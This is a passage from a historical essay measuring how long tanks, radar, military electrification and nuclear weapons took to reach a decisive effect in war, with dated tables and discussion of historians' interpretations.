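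The advance began in some confusion. Vehicles jammed the few roads through the Ardennes, where Allied bombers could have done severe damage but mostly did not try. *The Campaign in the West, 1940* (2010) quotes Frieser citing the officer who supplied the 1st Panzer Division. The officer recalled having no instructions for such an operation, only the task of reaching the Meuse in three days, and called the result "ad hoc improvisation". Staff officers worked out the general principles afterwards.

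Infantry and engineers crossed the river at Sedan in rubber boats on 13 May, while German aircraft bombed the French guns for hours. That evening many French artillerymen fled because of a rumour that German tanks were across. The first tanks did not cross until the next morning. Guderian then turned most of his force west without waiting to secure the bridgehead. His superiors ordered him to halt on 17 May, but he got permission for a "reconnaissance in force" and used it to keep going. His leading troops reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the best Allied armies in Belgium.

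French mistakes helped the Germans. *The war in the West, 1939–1940* (2015), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, describes the orders given to General Flavigny, who had the tanks to counter-attack at Sedan. He was told to seal off the breakthrough with a defensive line and also to attack as soon as possible. He could not do both with the same tanks, and he spread them out along the line.

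In *The Germans and the Exercise of Military Power*, Newland reads Frieser's book as showing that the Germans had no revolutionary doctrine and won because they handled large formations skillfully, their commanders seized opportunities outside the plan, and the Allies made mistakes. Citino reads Frieser's book as describing a victory for superior doctrine. The two readings differ less than they seem to, since by doctrine Citino means the old war of movement.

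Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* objects more strongly, arguing that the German army trained its officers to disobey as Guderian did, so it makes little sense to call the result luck. Guderian had set out the main ideas in a book in 1937 and had deliberately put radios in tanks. Citino adds, in an interview with Laurence Rees, that Guderian had played through the Meuse crossing in a war game a few weeks earlier. This is good evidence that the Germans did not improvise everything. It explains much less about the choice of plan, which depended partly on a lost aircraft, or about the failure of Allied bombers to attack the roads. The most reasonable conclusion is that Germany had trained well for armoured battles but had no settled doctrine for winning a whole campaign with them.

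### What the 25 years measure

If Frieser is broadly right, Germany won in 1940 with an incomplete doctrine, against opponents who could have stopped it at several points. It had also had panzer divisions for only five years. It would then be misleading to treat the 25 years from 1915 to 1940 as the time armies needed to perfect a tank doctrine.

The date of 1940 is more certain than this explanation of it. If the French had held the Meuse, German tanks might have had their first decisive effect a year or two later, against the Soviet Union, or the Allies might have found a use for their own. A somewhat earlier date is possible, but Germany had very few tanks heavier than the Panzer II in 1938. Since Europe's great powers fought no major land war against each other between the early 1920s and 1939, nobody can know whether the British brigade of 1931 could have beaten a large army of its day.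 A range of about 23 to 28 years seems fair.

Much of that time went into improving the tank itself. The heavy British tanks of 1918 moved at between walking and jogging pace and wore out in days, whereas a Panzer III could do about 25 miles an hour on a road. Fitzsimonds and van Tol likewise stress that tanks needed years of work before they were reliable enough to lead a rapid advance. The tanks' success in 1940 also depended on aircraft and on the infantry who crossed the Meuse ahead of them. But the result can still be credited largely to the tank, because infantry on foot could not have reached the Channel in a week, and a slower advance would have given the Allies time to withdraw or close the gap.

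### How long the German lead lasted

In June 1941 the German army attacked the Soviet Union, which had more than 20,000 tanks. Well over a thousand of these were new T-34s and KVs, which had better guns and armour than most of the tanks they faced. The Red Army was still rebuilding its mechanised corps, and many crews had little training, few spare parts and no radio. It lost most of its tanks within six months. By December the Germans had failed to take Moscow, but Citino writes that they had inflicted four million casualties, about three million of whom were prisoners.

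The Soviet command broke up its remaining mechanised corps that summer and fought with small brigades, the largest units its surviving officers could control. It formed new tank corps in the spring of 1942 and tank armies soon after. The first results were bad, and the Germans destroyed a large Soviet armoured force near Kharkov in May. *The Evolution of Soviet Tank and Mechanized Forces* attributes the eventual recovery to pre-war theory combined with experience gained through "fierce battles and bloody failures". Soviet factories also built about 24,000 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1942, roughly four times as many as Germany built.

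On 19 November 1942 Soviet tank and mechanised corps broke through the Romanian armies on either side of Stalingrad. Four days later they met behind the city, encircling more than 200,000 German and allied troops. Germany had carried out the same kind of operation against France, though the Soviets had chosen weaker troops to break through. In February and March 1943 Manstein cut off overextended Soviet forces and retook Kharkov, showing that German armour could still win in open country. In July the Germans attacked at Kursk with their newest tanks, but the Soviets were expecting them. The Germans failed to break through, and the Red Army held the initiative after that.

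Germany's armoured lead lasted about two and a half years if it ended at Stalingrad, or a little over three if it ended at Kursk.

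## Radar, and the slower spread of electricity behind it

Radar had its decisive effect in 1940, the same year as the tank, but the length of the lag depends on the starting date. In the late summer of that year, a chain of radar stations helped the RAF to deny Germany control of the air over southern England. Counting from February 1935, when a test near Daventry, in the English Midlands, showed that radio waves could reveal an approaching aircraft, the lag is five years, much shorter than the tank's. But the German physicist Heinrich Hertz had shown by 1888 that metal reflects radio waves, which makes the lag 52 years. Another German, Christian Hülsmeyer, used the effect to detect ships in 1904, 36 years before the RAF's success.

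| Start | To 1940: Battle of Britain | To 1943: the Atlantic |
|---|---|---|
| Hertz's radio waves, 1888 | 52 | 55 |
| Hülsmeyer's ship detector, 1904 | 36 | 39 |
| Daventry test, 1935 | 5 | 8 |
| First combat use, 1939 | 1 | 4 |

### A ship detector without buyers

Hertz did not expect his waves to be useful over any distance, and thought a few tens of metres was the limit. He detected them in a dark room by watching through a magnifying lens for tiny sparks across a gap of less than 0.3 mm (Bauer, 2005, *Christian Hülsmeyer and about the early days of radar inventions*).

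Hülsmeyer demonstrated his "Telemobiloskop" beside the Rhine in Cologne in May 1904. It rang a bell when a barge passed several hundred metres away. In June he showed it to the main Atlantic shipping lines in Rotterdam. ETHW's *Milestones:Radar Predecessor, 1904*, an entry in an online history of engineering, reports that neither the shipping lines nor the navies were interested, presumably because they thought Marconi's new radio telegraph would be enough.

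Robert Watson-Watt, the Scottish physicist who later led the British work, maintained that Hülsmeyer's device was not radar because it did not measure distance. According to ETHW, however, a patent granted to Hülsmeyer in 1906 covered distance measurement. Watson-Watt's objection would also rule out his own Daventry test, which detected an aircraft without measuring its distance. Colin argues more convincingly in *Radar Innovation and Proofs from C.Hülsmeyer* that Hülsmeyer invented radio location but did not demonstrate its value, because the known tests show detection only at very short range.

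1904 is therefore a defensible device date for detecting ships but a poor one for detecting aircraft. Hülsmeyer had a spark transmitter and no way to amplify a faint echo. Over the next thirty years, engineers developed valves that could amplify one and cathode-ray tubes that could display it as it arrived. Much of this work was for broadcasting, telephones and atmospheric research. For most of the 36 years, nobody could have built a usable weapon, so armed forces were not neglecting one.

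### Daventry

The Air Ministry came to radar after asking Watson-Watt in January 1935 whether radio waves could be used as a death ray to damage enemy aircraft, according to UKSSDC's *1935*, a page from a British space-science data centre. He answered that they could not, and suggested using them to detect aircraft instead. His memorandum of 12 February combined a method of measuring the height of electrically charged layers in the atmosphere with a method of finding the direction of thunderstorms.

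On 26 February 1935, Robert Watson-Watt and his colleague Arnold Wilkins set up a receiver near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry and picked up reflections from a bomber about eight miles away. The Royal Society's *Tracking radar* (2019) describes this as the first successful test of radar in the United Kingdom. The government soon funded the work, so 1935 is the date of both the British programme and the first British device. The United States Navy's research laboratory had begun a small project on radio detection in 1931. If we used that as the programme date for the great powers as a group, the lag would be nine years.

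### From an echo to an interception

Watson-Watt cared more about getting a working set soon than about getting a good one. His network, which the RAF named Chain Home, used wavelengths of roughly 10 to 14 metres because engineers already knew how to produce strong signals at those wavelengths. Such long wavelengths required large antennas. DeGering's *Radar Contact* gives heights of 350 feet for the steel transmitter towers and 240 feet for the wooden receiver towers, neither of which rotated. The range was eventually about 120 miles.

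Radar operators, many of them women, measured the distance to a raid from the delay of its echo, which was about 0.64 milliseconds for aircraft 60 miles away. They found the direction by comparing the signal in different aerials, which was much less exact, and judged the number of aircraft from the look of the echo, which took experience.

Neighbouring stations often reported the same raid in different places. Staff in a "filter room" had to decide which reports belonged together and where the aircraft were. Because the stations measured distance more reliably than direction, staff could draw an arc around each of two stations and find where the arcs crossed. They then telephoned a single position to the operations rooms, where plotters used rakes to move markers across a large map. Chain Home faced out to sea, so volunteers of the Observer Corps followed the raid by eye and ear once it crossed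 the coast.

Fighter Command had four groups, divided into 27 sectors. The group controller chose which squadrons to send up, and a sector controller then gave the flight leader a course and height by radio. To do this, the sector controller needed a new position for every raid about once a minute. The radios of early 1940 had a range of only 35 to 40 miles with an aircraft at 15,000 feet, and BBC programmes sometimes interfered with them.

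The RAF needed early warning because the Channel is only about 21 miles wide at its narrowest. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour could cross it there in a little over six minutes, less time than a Spitfire needed to climb to 20,000 feet. Without warning, the RAF would have had to keep fighters in the air all day, burning fuel and tiring their pilots. Britain's Chain Home radar could detect German formations while they were still gathering over France.

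### Trials without radar

In 1936 it was far from clear that radar would work. According to Penley's *Early Radar History*, the first station, at Bawdsey on the Suffolk coast, was operating by that August. The IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015) describes the first attempt to demonstrate it as "almost disastrous".

Before better radar sets were available, Henry Tizard, the chemist who chaired the Air Ministry's committee on air defence, wanted to find out how long fighters would need to intercept a bomber if someone on the ground knew its approximate position ten minutes before it reached the coast. The RAF began trials to answer this at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent, on 5 August 1936. *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’* is the fullest recent account of them, written by Campbell, whose father, Sholto Douglas, arranged the trials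 for the Air Ministry. As late as April 1937, the trials used radio bearings on the aircraft's own transmissions instead of radar.

At first the bombers flew a straight course from a known point, and fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers started to turn at will, the controllers had to keep working out new courses, and some interceptions failed. Tizard suggested a rule. The controller draws a line from the fighter to the bomber and measures the angle between that line and the bomber's course. He sends the fighter at the same angle from its end of the line. The two courses form the equal sides of a triangle, so aircraft of equal speed meet at its tip, and a faster fighter gets there first. If the bomber turns, the controller draws a new line. By April 1937, controllers had brought fighters within three miles of the bomber in 17 of 20 runs, even though it was changing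 its height, speed and course.

Three miles was close enough in daylight, because a pilot could usually see a bomber at that distance. The scientists also learned from the result how accurate their stations had to be. By the time Chain Home was ready, in 1939, controllers and pilots had almost three years of practice. If the RAF had started these trials only then, it would probably have had to learn interception during the battle. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* says that Watson-Watt set up a group at Bawdsey in 1937 to work on reporting as part of the invention, and that this group developed the filter room with the RAF. An exercise in August 1937 tested the room with plots from three stations.

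Some of the organisation was older than radar. *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007) traces the system's handling of information to the First World War, when German bombers attacked London and the British built a network of observers, telephones and control rooms to defend against them. Measured from 1917, the organisation that won in 1940 took 23 years to develop. The five-year lag is accurate for the British radar sets, but when they arrived the air force already had a system that could handle their reports.

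### The summer of 1940

DeGering puts the RAF's strength at about 600 Hurricanes and Spitfires, against nearly 1,000 Messerschmitt 109 fighters and more than 1,400 bombers. British controllers could leave some attacks alone, send small formations against others and keep the squadrons from all being on the ground refuelling at once.

The reports were often wrong. On 15 August operators in the north estimated a raid at about 30 aircraft, and the fighters that met it found well over 100. The warning still allowed those fighters to intercept the raid, and the controller sent up more squadrons in time to inflict heavy losses. German commanders also helped the RAF by shifting their attacks from airfields to other targets, and the Royal Navy would have been a serious obstacle to an invasion even if the RAF had lost. Still, without radar, so small a fighter force probably could not have denied Germany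 control of the air.

This outcome also dates the decisive effect of aircraft to 1940, so the two lags share an end point and are not independent evidence.

The system also did not work at night. Controllers could not bring a fighter close enough for its pilot to see a bomber in the dark, so fighters needed their own radar. According to Campbell, this radar did not become effective until 1941, when the heavy German night raids on British cities were almost over.

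### Better German sets

Germany also had radar. Its navy had sponsored experiments by 1934, and by 1939 it had the Freya, an early-warning set with a rotating aerial and a wavelength of about 2.4 metres. The Würzburg, which followed in 1940, used a wavelength of about half a metre and was accurate enough to direct guns. Both were in many ways better engineered than Chain Home.

On 18 December 1939, a German Freya radar detected British bombers about 70 miles from the coast. The report took so long to reach the fighters that most of them attacked only after the bombers had been over Wilhelmshaven, but fighters and anti-aircraft guns still destroyed 12 of the 22 bombers. Germany could therefore use radar in defence, but it had not built a national system for directing fighters with it by day because its air force expected to be attacking. Adolf Galland, a leading German fighter pilot, later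 said of the British system, "We had nothing of the kind."

The Germans also failed to work out what the British towers were for. In May 1939 they sent the airship *Graf Zeppelin* along the English coast with a cabin full of radio receivers. DeGering recounts that the crew heard only loud static, while the British, using Chain Home, knew the airship's position better than its own navigator did.

Once British bombers began arriving in large numbers, Germany built a line of radar stations from Denmark to France, each directing a night fighter in its own area. In 1942 the RAF responded by sending its bombers through the line in a dense stream. A station could usually control only one interception at a time, so most of the bombers got past.

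### Ten centimetres in the Atlantic

The width of a radar's beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial. At 1.5 metres, the wavelength of early British airborne radar, a beam of eight degrees needs an aerial more than ten metres across, which no fighter could carry. At a wavelength of ten centimetres, the same beam needs an aerial about 70 centimetres across. No valve available at the time produced enough power at so short a wavelength. Bournemouth University's *The Magnetron* notes that British airborne sets stayed at 1.5 metres until the cavity magnetron arrived.

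John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at Birmingham University, first ran their cavity magnetron in February 1940. It was a small copper block with holes cut into it. Electrons circling in a magnetic field made the holes resonate, much as breath makes a whistle resonate, and produced several hundred watts of radio waves at a wavelength of about ten centimetres. That September the Tizard Mission took a magnetron to the United States, where a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to design radar sets around it.

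U-boats of this period spent most of their time on the surface and dived mainly to attack or escape. In 1942, aircraft with searchlights and radar of 1.5-metre wavelength began to surprise them at night. That autumn Germany introduced the Metox, a receiver that picked up the radar's signals early enough for the crew to dive. The Metox could not detect the ten-centimetre radar that British aircraft began using in March 1943. In May Germany lost about 40 U-boats and withdrew the rest from the main convoy routes in the North Atlantic.

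That would be a lag of three years from the magnetron to a decisive effect, but the credit is much more divided than in 1940. The Allies also had more escorts that spring, aircraft with the range to cover the middle of the ocean, small carriers, radio direction-finders and decoded German messages. Radar on ships and aircraft helped most of these work.

Germany recovered a magnetron from a British bomber that crashed near Rotterdam in February 1943. U-boats got a warning receiver for ten-centimetre radar that autumn, so the lead at this wavelength lasted well under a year.

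The British countered German radar with strips of metallised paper, which they called Window. The strips were about 27 centimetres long, half the wavelength of the Würzburg radar, and a cloud of them returned an echo like a bomber's. The RAF had held Window back for more than a year because it feared Germany would copy it. It first used the strips over Hamburg on 24 July 1943, and lost 12 of 791 aircraft. The Germans then let their fighters hunt more freely and introduced airborne radar on a longer wavelength, which was much less vulnerable to Window. In March 1944 the RAF lost 95 bombers in a single raid on Nuremberg.

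Ding and Dafoe report that the US government office in charge of wartime research spent 128 million of its 457 million dollars on radar and radar countermeasures, more than on anything else. They also cite an estimate that Allied countermeasures cut the effectiveness of German anti-aircraft fire by 70 to 75 percent. The estimate is rough because it comes from interrogations of German gun crews and scientists.

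### Electricity as a military technology

Ding and Dafoe regard radar as a late product of a much larger change, the electrification of armed forces. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, spreads to many uses and depends on complementary inventions. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but gained a great deal once they had redesigned their buildings to give every machine its own motor. In the United States, this took until the 1920s.

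Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces similarly, through many small applications and higher industrial output more than through any one weapon. The largest effects come late, because people have to learn new skills and reorganise. The advantage goes to states whose civilian industry is strong in the technology, because that industry supplies most of the engineers, equipment and standards. Other scholars had instead expected commercial technologies to spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces.

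To test this, they follow military electrification from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War, using engineering journals, officers' writings and the records of men who appealed against conscription. They compare electricity with the submarine, which navies adopted in the same period but which had few other uses. If the two developed differently, the cause should be the technology rather than the period or the character of the armed forces. They also compare Britain with Russia.

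Their timetable covers two applications, each in a service that adopted it early and one that adopted it late.

| | Radio: navies | Radio: air forces | Electric gun firing: navies | Electric gun firing: armies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling invention | 1888 | 1888 | 1886 | 1886 |
| Introduced | 1900 | 1916–1918 | early 1870s | 1950s |
| First used in war | 1904–1905 | First World War | 1914–1918 | 1960s |
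| Widespread adoption | 1914 | 1938 | by 1914 | 1960s |

The radio columns support the argument quite well. Navies took 26 years from Hertz's work to adopt radio widely, and air forces took 50. The gun columns support it less well. The British navy introduced electric firing more than a decade before the electric motor, which the table lists as its enabling invention. The army entry is the minigun, an electrically driven machine gun that American forces used in Vietnam, which has little in common with firing a battleship's guns from a central position. For the navy, "widespread" means half the British battle fleet.

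The best evidence that organisation caused some of the delay comes from the United States Navy, which could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Captains had been in sole command of their ships once out of sight of land, and senior officers saw that radio would let others give them orders at sea. Even Bradley Fiske, a naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Higher civilian pay was a separate problem. Before 1914, an electrician-sergeant in the American army earned about 40 dollars a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about 100.

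### Britain, Russia and the choice of dates

Russia's army worked hard at electrification, training scientists, subsidising firms and testing equipment. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts, which the First World War cut off. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians could not reliably encrypt their radio messages, so the Germans read the marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners.

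Russia did much better with submarines. Its *Bars* class sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 there during the whole war. Ding and Dafoe conclude that general backwardness cannot explain why Russia did so badly with electricity.

Comparing Britain with Russia helps, but it cannot separate the causes as cleanly as Ding and Dafoe would like. They describe submarines as an application of electricity, but they also report that Russian submarines suffered because their engines came from Germany. Russia's defeat at Tannenberg had other causes too, including poor supply and two Russian generals who failed to support each other. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case, and Britain and Russia are only one pair of countries within it, which differed in many ways besides electricity.

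The contrast in timing also depends partly on where the count starts. Ding and Dafoe count the submarine's spread from the *Holland* in 1900, a mature design, but count electricity's from inventions that came long before most of its military uses. If the count starts with the *Hunley* instead, the submarine took 49 years to reach every leading navy, about as long as radio took to reach air forces.

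The end date is even more open to dispute. They end the transformation in the Second World War, when electricity had spread across a wide range of military uses. That is a date for adoption, and some of their own evidence for decisive effects is much earlier. For example, in 1917 the British decoded the Zimmermann telegram, a German offer of alliance to Mexico that helped bring the United States into the First World War.

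| Start | To 1914: Tannenberg | To 1917: Zimmermann telegram | To 1939–1945: wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical dynamo, 1866 | 48 | 51 | 73–79 |
| Transformer, 1886 | 28 | 31 | 53–59 |

They also credit Prussia's victory over France in 1870 partly to its telegraph service, which would mean that electricity had a decisive effect only four years after the dynamo. But the telegraph ran on batteries and was already decades old, so including it would also require a start date earlier than the dynamo. They project that AI's gestation period could last until around the 2050s, about forty years from the early 2010s. The lags in the table would put the date between about 2040 and about 2090.

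The claim that electricity had broad effects survives these objections better than any specific estimate of how many years they took. Radar supports part of the claim about industry. Watson-Watt borrowed a broadcaster's transmitter for his first test and could buy valves and cathode-ray tubes from firms that made radios and televisions. Italy, with a weaker electrical industry, still had no radar on its warships when the British surprised and sank three of its cruisers at night off Cape Matapan in March 1941. But a strong electrical industry was not enough. Germany had Siemens and Telefunken, two of the strongest electrical companies in the world, yet Britain, not Germany, could use radar to direct its fighters in 1940.

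## Nuclear weapons: seven years to the bomb, longer to a changed balance

The atomic bomb went from a laboratory discovery to use in war in under seven years. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split, releasing a great deal of energy. On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico, and on 6 August it dropped another on Hiroshima. The principle date is therefore 1938, and the device date and first combat use are both 1945.

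The best start date for the programme is 1942, when the US Army took over the American research and began the Manhattan Project to build a bomb. Governments had spent small sums earlier. In October 1939, according to the Department of Energy, President Roosevelt agreed to explore atomic energy after an adviser briefed him on a letter from Albert Einstein. The German army was paying for uranium research by the end of that year. Most of this early money went on finding out whether a bomb was possible, but a strict reader could choose 1939, which would add three years to the lag.

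The lag from the first working device is about one month if the end point is Japan's surrender. But the bomb took roughly ten years to change what the United States and the Soviet Union, its only remaining peer, could do to each other.

| Start | To 1945: Japan's surrender | To 1955: thermonuclear bombers | To 1963: mutual vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1938 | 7 | 17 | 25 |
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | 3 | 13 | 21 |
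| Trinity test and first use, 1945 | 0 | 10 | 18 |

### Did the bombs make Japan surrender?

Japan was already losing badly. American submarines and mines had cut off most of its imports, and its navy was almost gone. From March 1945, General Curtis LeMay sent hundreds of B-29 bombers to drop incendiary bombs on Japan at night from low altitude (Boyne, 2007). The first major raid on Tokyo probably killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb did on the day it was dropped.

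Even so, Japan's leaders had not accepted the Allied terms by the start of August. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, the Soviet Union declared war on the 8th and invaded Manchuria early on the 9th, and the United States bombed Nagasaki later that morning. The six members of the Supreme War Council split evenly over whether to accept the terms with one condition or hold out for more conditions. Emperor Hirohito decided for peace that night.

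Richard Frank, in *Downfall* (1999), and the Japanese historian Sadao Asada attribute Japan's surrender mainly to the bomb. Hirohito told his foreign minister on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that the war had to end. Asada adds that the bomb let army leaders yield to a scientific marvel without admitting that they had lost on the battlefield. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gives more weight to the Soviet attack. Japan had endured the burning of more than sixty cities without surrendering, and its leaders still hoped that Moscow would mediate a better peace until the Soviets attacked on 9 August. Hirohito's statements support both sides. In his broadcast on 15 August, he spoke of a new and cruel bomb. Two days later, in a message to the armed forces, he mentioned the Soviet entry into the war but not the bomb.

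The United States Strategic Bombing Survey went further in 1946 and concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. Later historians have found this overconfident. Nobody can fully separate the effects of the bombs and the Soviet attack, which came within three days of each other, but the bombs probably shortened the war by weeks or months. That mattered enormously to the people who would otherwise have died, but it is much weaker evidence that the bombs changed the balance between great powers, since the United States was going to defeat Japan anyway.

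### Nine bombs for a plan that needed 196

For four years after Hiroshima only the United States had nuclear weapons, and for most of that time it had very few. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) describes the first joint American plan for a war with the Soviet Union, drawn up in 1946. The planners wanted to drop 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, but the United States had only nine at the time. They had not been given reliable information about the stockpile.

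American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recounts that when President Truman learned the true position in 1947, a witness saw the lines of his face deepen. Military planners then thought defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs.

The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet figures are outside estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP.

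| Year | US weapons | US explosive power, megatons | Soviet weapons (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,879.99 | 200 |

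Other counts of the American stockpile differ. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 32 bombs for 1947 and 235 for 1949, while the National Security Archive (2020), a research institute in Washington, gives 720 for Truman's last year in office. By any of these counts, the United States reached the 400 bombs its planners had asked for only after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb.

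Production was slow because plutonium was scarce and the early bombs were similar to laboratory instruments. A team of about forty men needed roughly two days to assemble one. Tests in the Pacific in 1948 proved designs that needed less fissile material per bomb, which helps explain the jump that year. The government also expanded the industry. *Building the Bombs* (Loeber 2002), a history of the American weapons plants, puts the workforce at about 55,000 in 1947 and over 142,000 in 1952.

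Delivering the bombs was a separate problem. Each weighed around 10,000 pounds, so only the largest bombers could carry one, and the B-29 could not reach most Soviet targets without bases in Britain or closer to the Soviet border. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, had only 22 B-29s able to carry atomic bombs in 1947, according to Jacob Battle. SAC also had no access to the bombs, because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept them. LeMay took over SAC in October 1948 and the following January ordered his crews to make a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, from high altitude and in bad weather. By his account, none of the aircraft completed the mission as planned.

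The plans of 1949 were better, but American officers doubted that the plans would win a war. Under a plan called Trojan, SAC would have attacked 70 Soviet cities with 133 bombs, eight of them on Moscow. (Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950* gives 147 bombs.) That May, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that such an attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself bring surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The next plan, Offtackle, called for 220 bombs, but a study then found that SAC could not carry out the whole bombing programme.

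### The monopoly in Berlin and Eastern Europe

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States little control over Soviet policy. Between 1945 and 1948 the Soviet Union imposed communist governments across Eastern Europe, and in February 1948 the Czechoslovak communists seized power with Soviet backing. In 1946 the United States offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority and eventually give up its own bombs. Soviet diplomats rejected the offer, arguing that it would preserve the American monopoly in the meantime.

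Stalin was also willing to risk a confrontation. In June 1948 he blocked the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain as a warning, though none could carry an atomic bomb. He also supplied the city by air for almost a year. Stalin did not order his forces to shoot down the transport aircraft, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb may have contributed to his restraint, but he could also see that the airlift was working and that a war with the United States would be ruinous for a country that had just lost more than 20 million people.

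There is little evidence that Stalin intended to overrun western Europe, though Winston Churchill believed that only the American bomb had kept the Soviet army from doing so. If Churchill was right, the bomb had its decisive effect before 1949, a lag of four years or less. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concludes that the bomb probably made Stalin more cautious about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look intimidated. The American monopoly had a real political effect by making it easier for the United States to promise in 1949 to defend western Europe, where it had few troops. But that promise relied on a threat that American officers were not sure they could carry out.

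In late 1950, when the United States had almost 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union about five, China sent an army into Korea to fight American troops. The American lead was evidently not enough to keep China, a Soviet ally, out of the war.

### Whether to strike first

Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear lead before it disappeared. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, officers often blurred the difference between a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be worse off later, and a pre-emptive strike on an enemy who seems about to attack. LeMay told a conference of commanders that he was not proposing to attack Russia the next day, but that he saw no reason to wait for the first blow once an attack was clearly coming. George Kenney, who had commanded SAC before him, argued that a war would not really be preventive because "we are already at war". In August 1950 the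 Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech.

The argument for preventive war was that the Soviet Union was certain to get the bomb, and each year of waiting would make a later war more destructive. The moral objection was that the United States would have had to kill millions of people who had not attacked it. There was also a practical objection, because on the Harmon committee's figures SAC could not have forced a surrender in 1949, and the Soviet army would probably have occupied western Europe in response.

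By the mid-1950s the practical objection had changed. The United States had many more bombs and much better bombers, while most Soviet bombers could have reached America only on one-way missions. LeMay claimed in retirement that at one time in the 1950s the United States could have won with very few losses of its own. He may have been right about American losses, but Soviet weapons could already reach London and Paris. President Eisenhower heard the option of preventive war in a 1953 study of national strategy, replied that there were not enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets, and ruled the option out. A pre-emptive strike nevertheless became a standard option in American war plans, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

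So the United States probably had its greatest military advantage several years after its monopoly had ended, and it chose not to use it.

### The Soviet bomb and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Spies inside the Manhattan Project, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied the design of the Nagasaki weapon, which Soviet scientists copied closely. Five days after the test, an American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust east of the Kamchatka peninsula. Chemists in California found that the radioactive elements in the dust had all formed at the same time, as they would in a nuclear explosion. The test surprised American planners, who in 1948 had prepared a plan for a war in 1952 on the assumption that the Soviet Union would still have no bomb.

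In January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb. Such a bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which requires immense heat and pressure. Nobody yet knew how to create these conditions, since chemical explosives could not compress the fuel enough. Early in 1951 Stanislaw Ulam suggested compressing the fuel with a fission bomb, and Edward Teller proposed using the bomb's X-rays to do it. In November 1952 the first full test, called Mike, had a yield of about ten megatons, some 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The apparatus weighed more than 70 tons, so it was not yet a weapon. As Loeber notes, the first thermonuclear warhead entered the stockpile on an emergency basis in 1954.

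Between 1954 and 1955 the number of American warheads rose by about two-fifths, while their total explosive power rose more than eightfold. The added power made up for many of the weaknesses of 1949. A few bombers could now wreck a country if they got through, and a crew could miss by miles and still destroy its target. The first B-52s, which could reach the Soviet Union from American bases by refuelling in the air, joined SAC in 1955.

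The best date for a decisive effect between the two powers is therefore 1955, ten years after Trinity. Both sides had begun to change their behaviour. NATO had set a target of 96 divisions in 1952, but its members soon gave up trying to match the Soviet army, and in December 1954 they agreed to plan on using nuclear weapons from the start of a war. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, warned that a world war would end civilisation. His rivals made him withdraw the remark, but in 1956 their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that war with the capitalist states was no longer inevitable.

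The United States was also careful by then. In 1956 it gave no military help to the Hungarian revolt against Soviet control, partly for fear of a general war. But it had not fought for Eastern Europe during its nuclear monopoly either, so Hungary is only modest evidence that Soviet bombs made it more careful.

### Forces that could survive an attack

Even a large nuclear stockpile can be vulnerable to a surprise attack. In the 1950s the United States relied on aircraft parked at a limited number of bases to deliver most of its bombs. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that deterrence required a force that could survive such an attack and still strike back, which strategists call a secure retaliatory, or second-strike, force. Without one, each side has a reason to strike first in a crisis.

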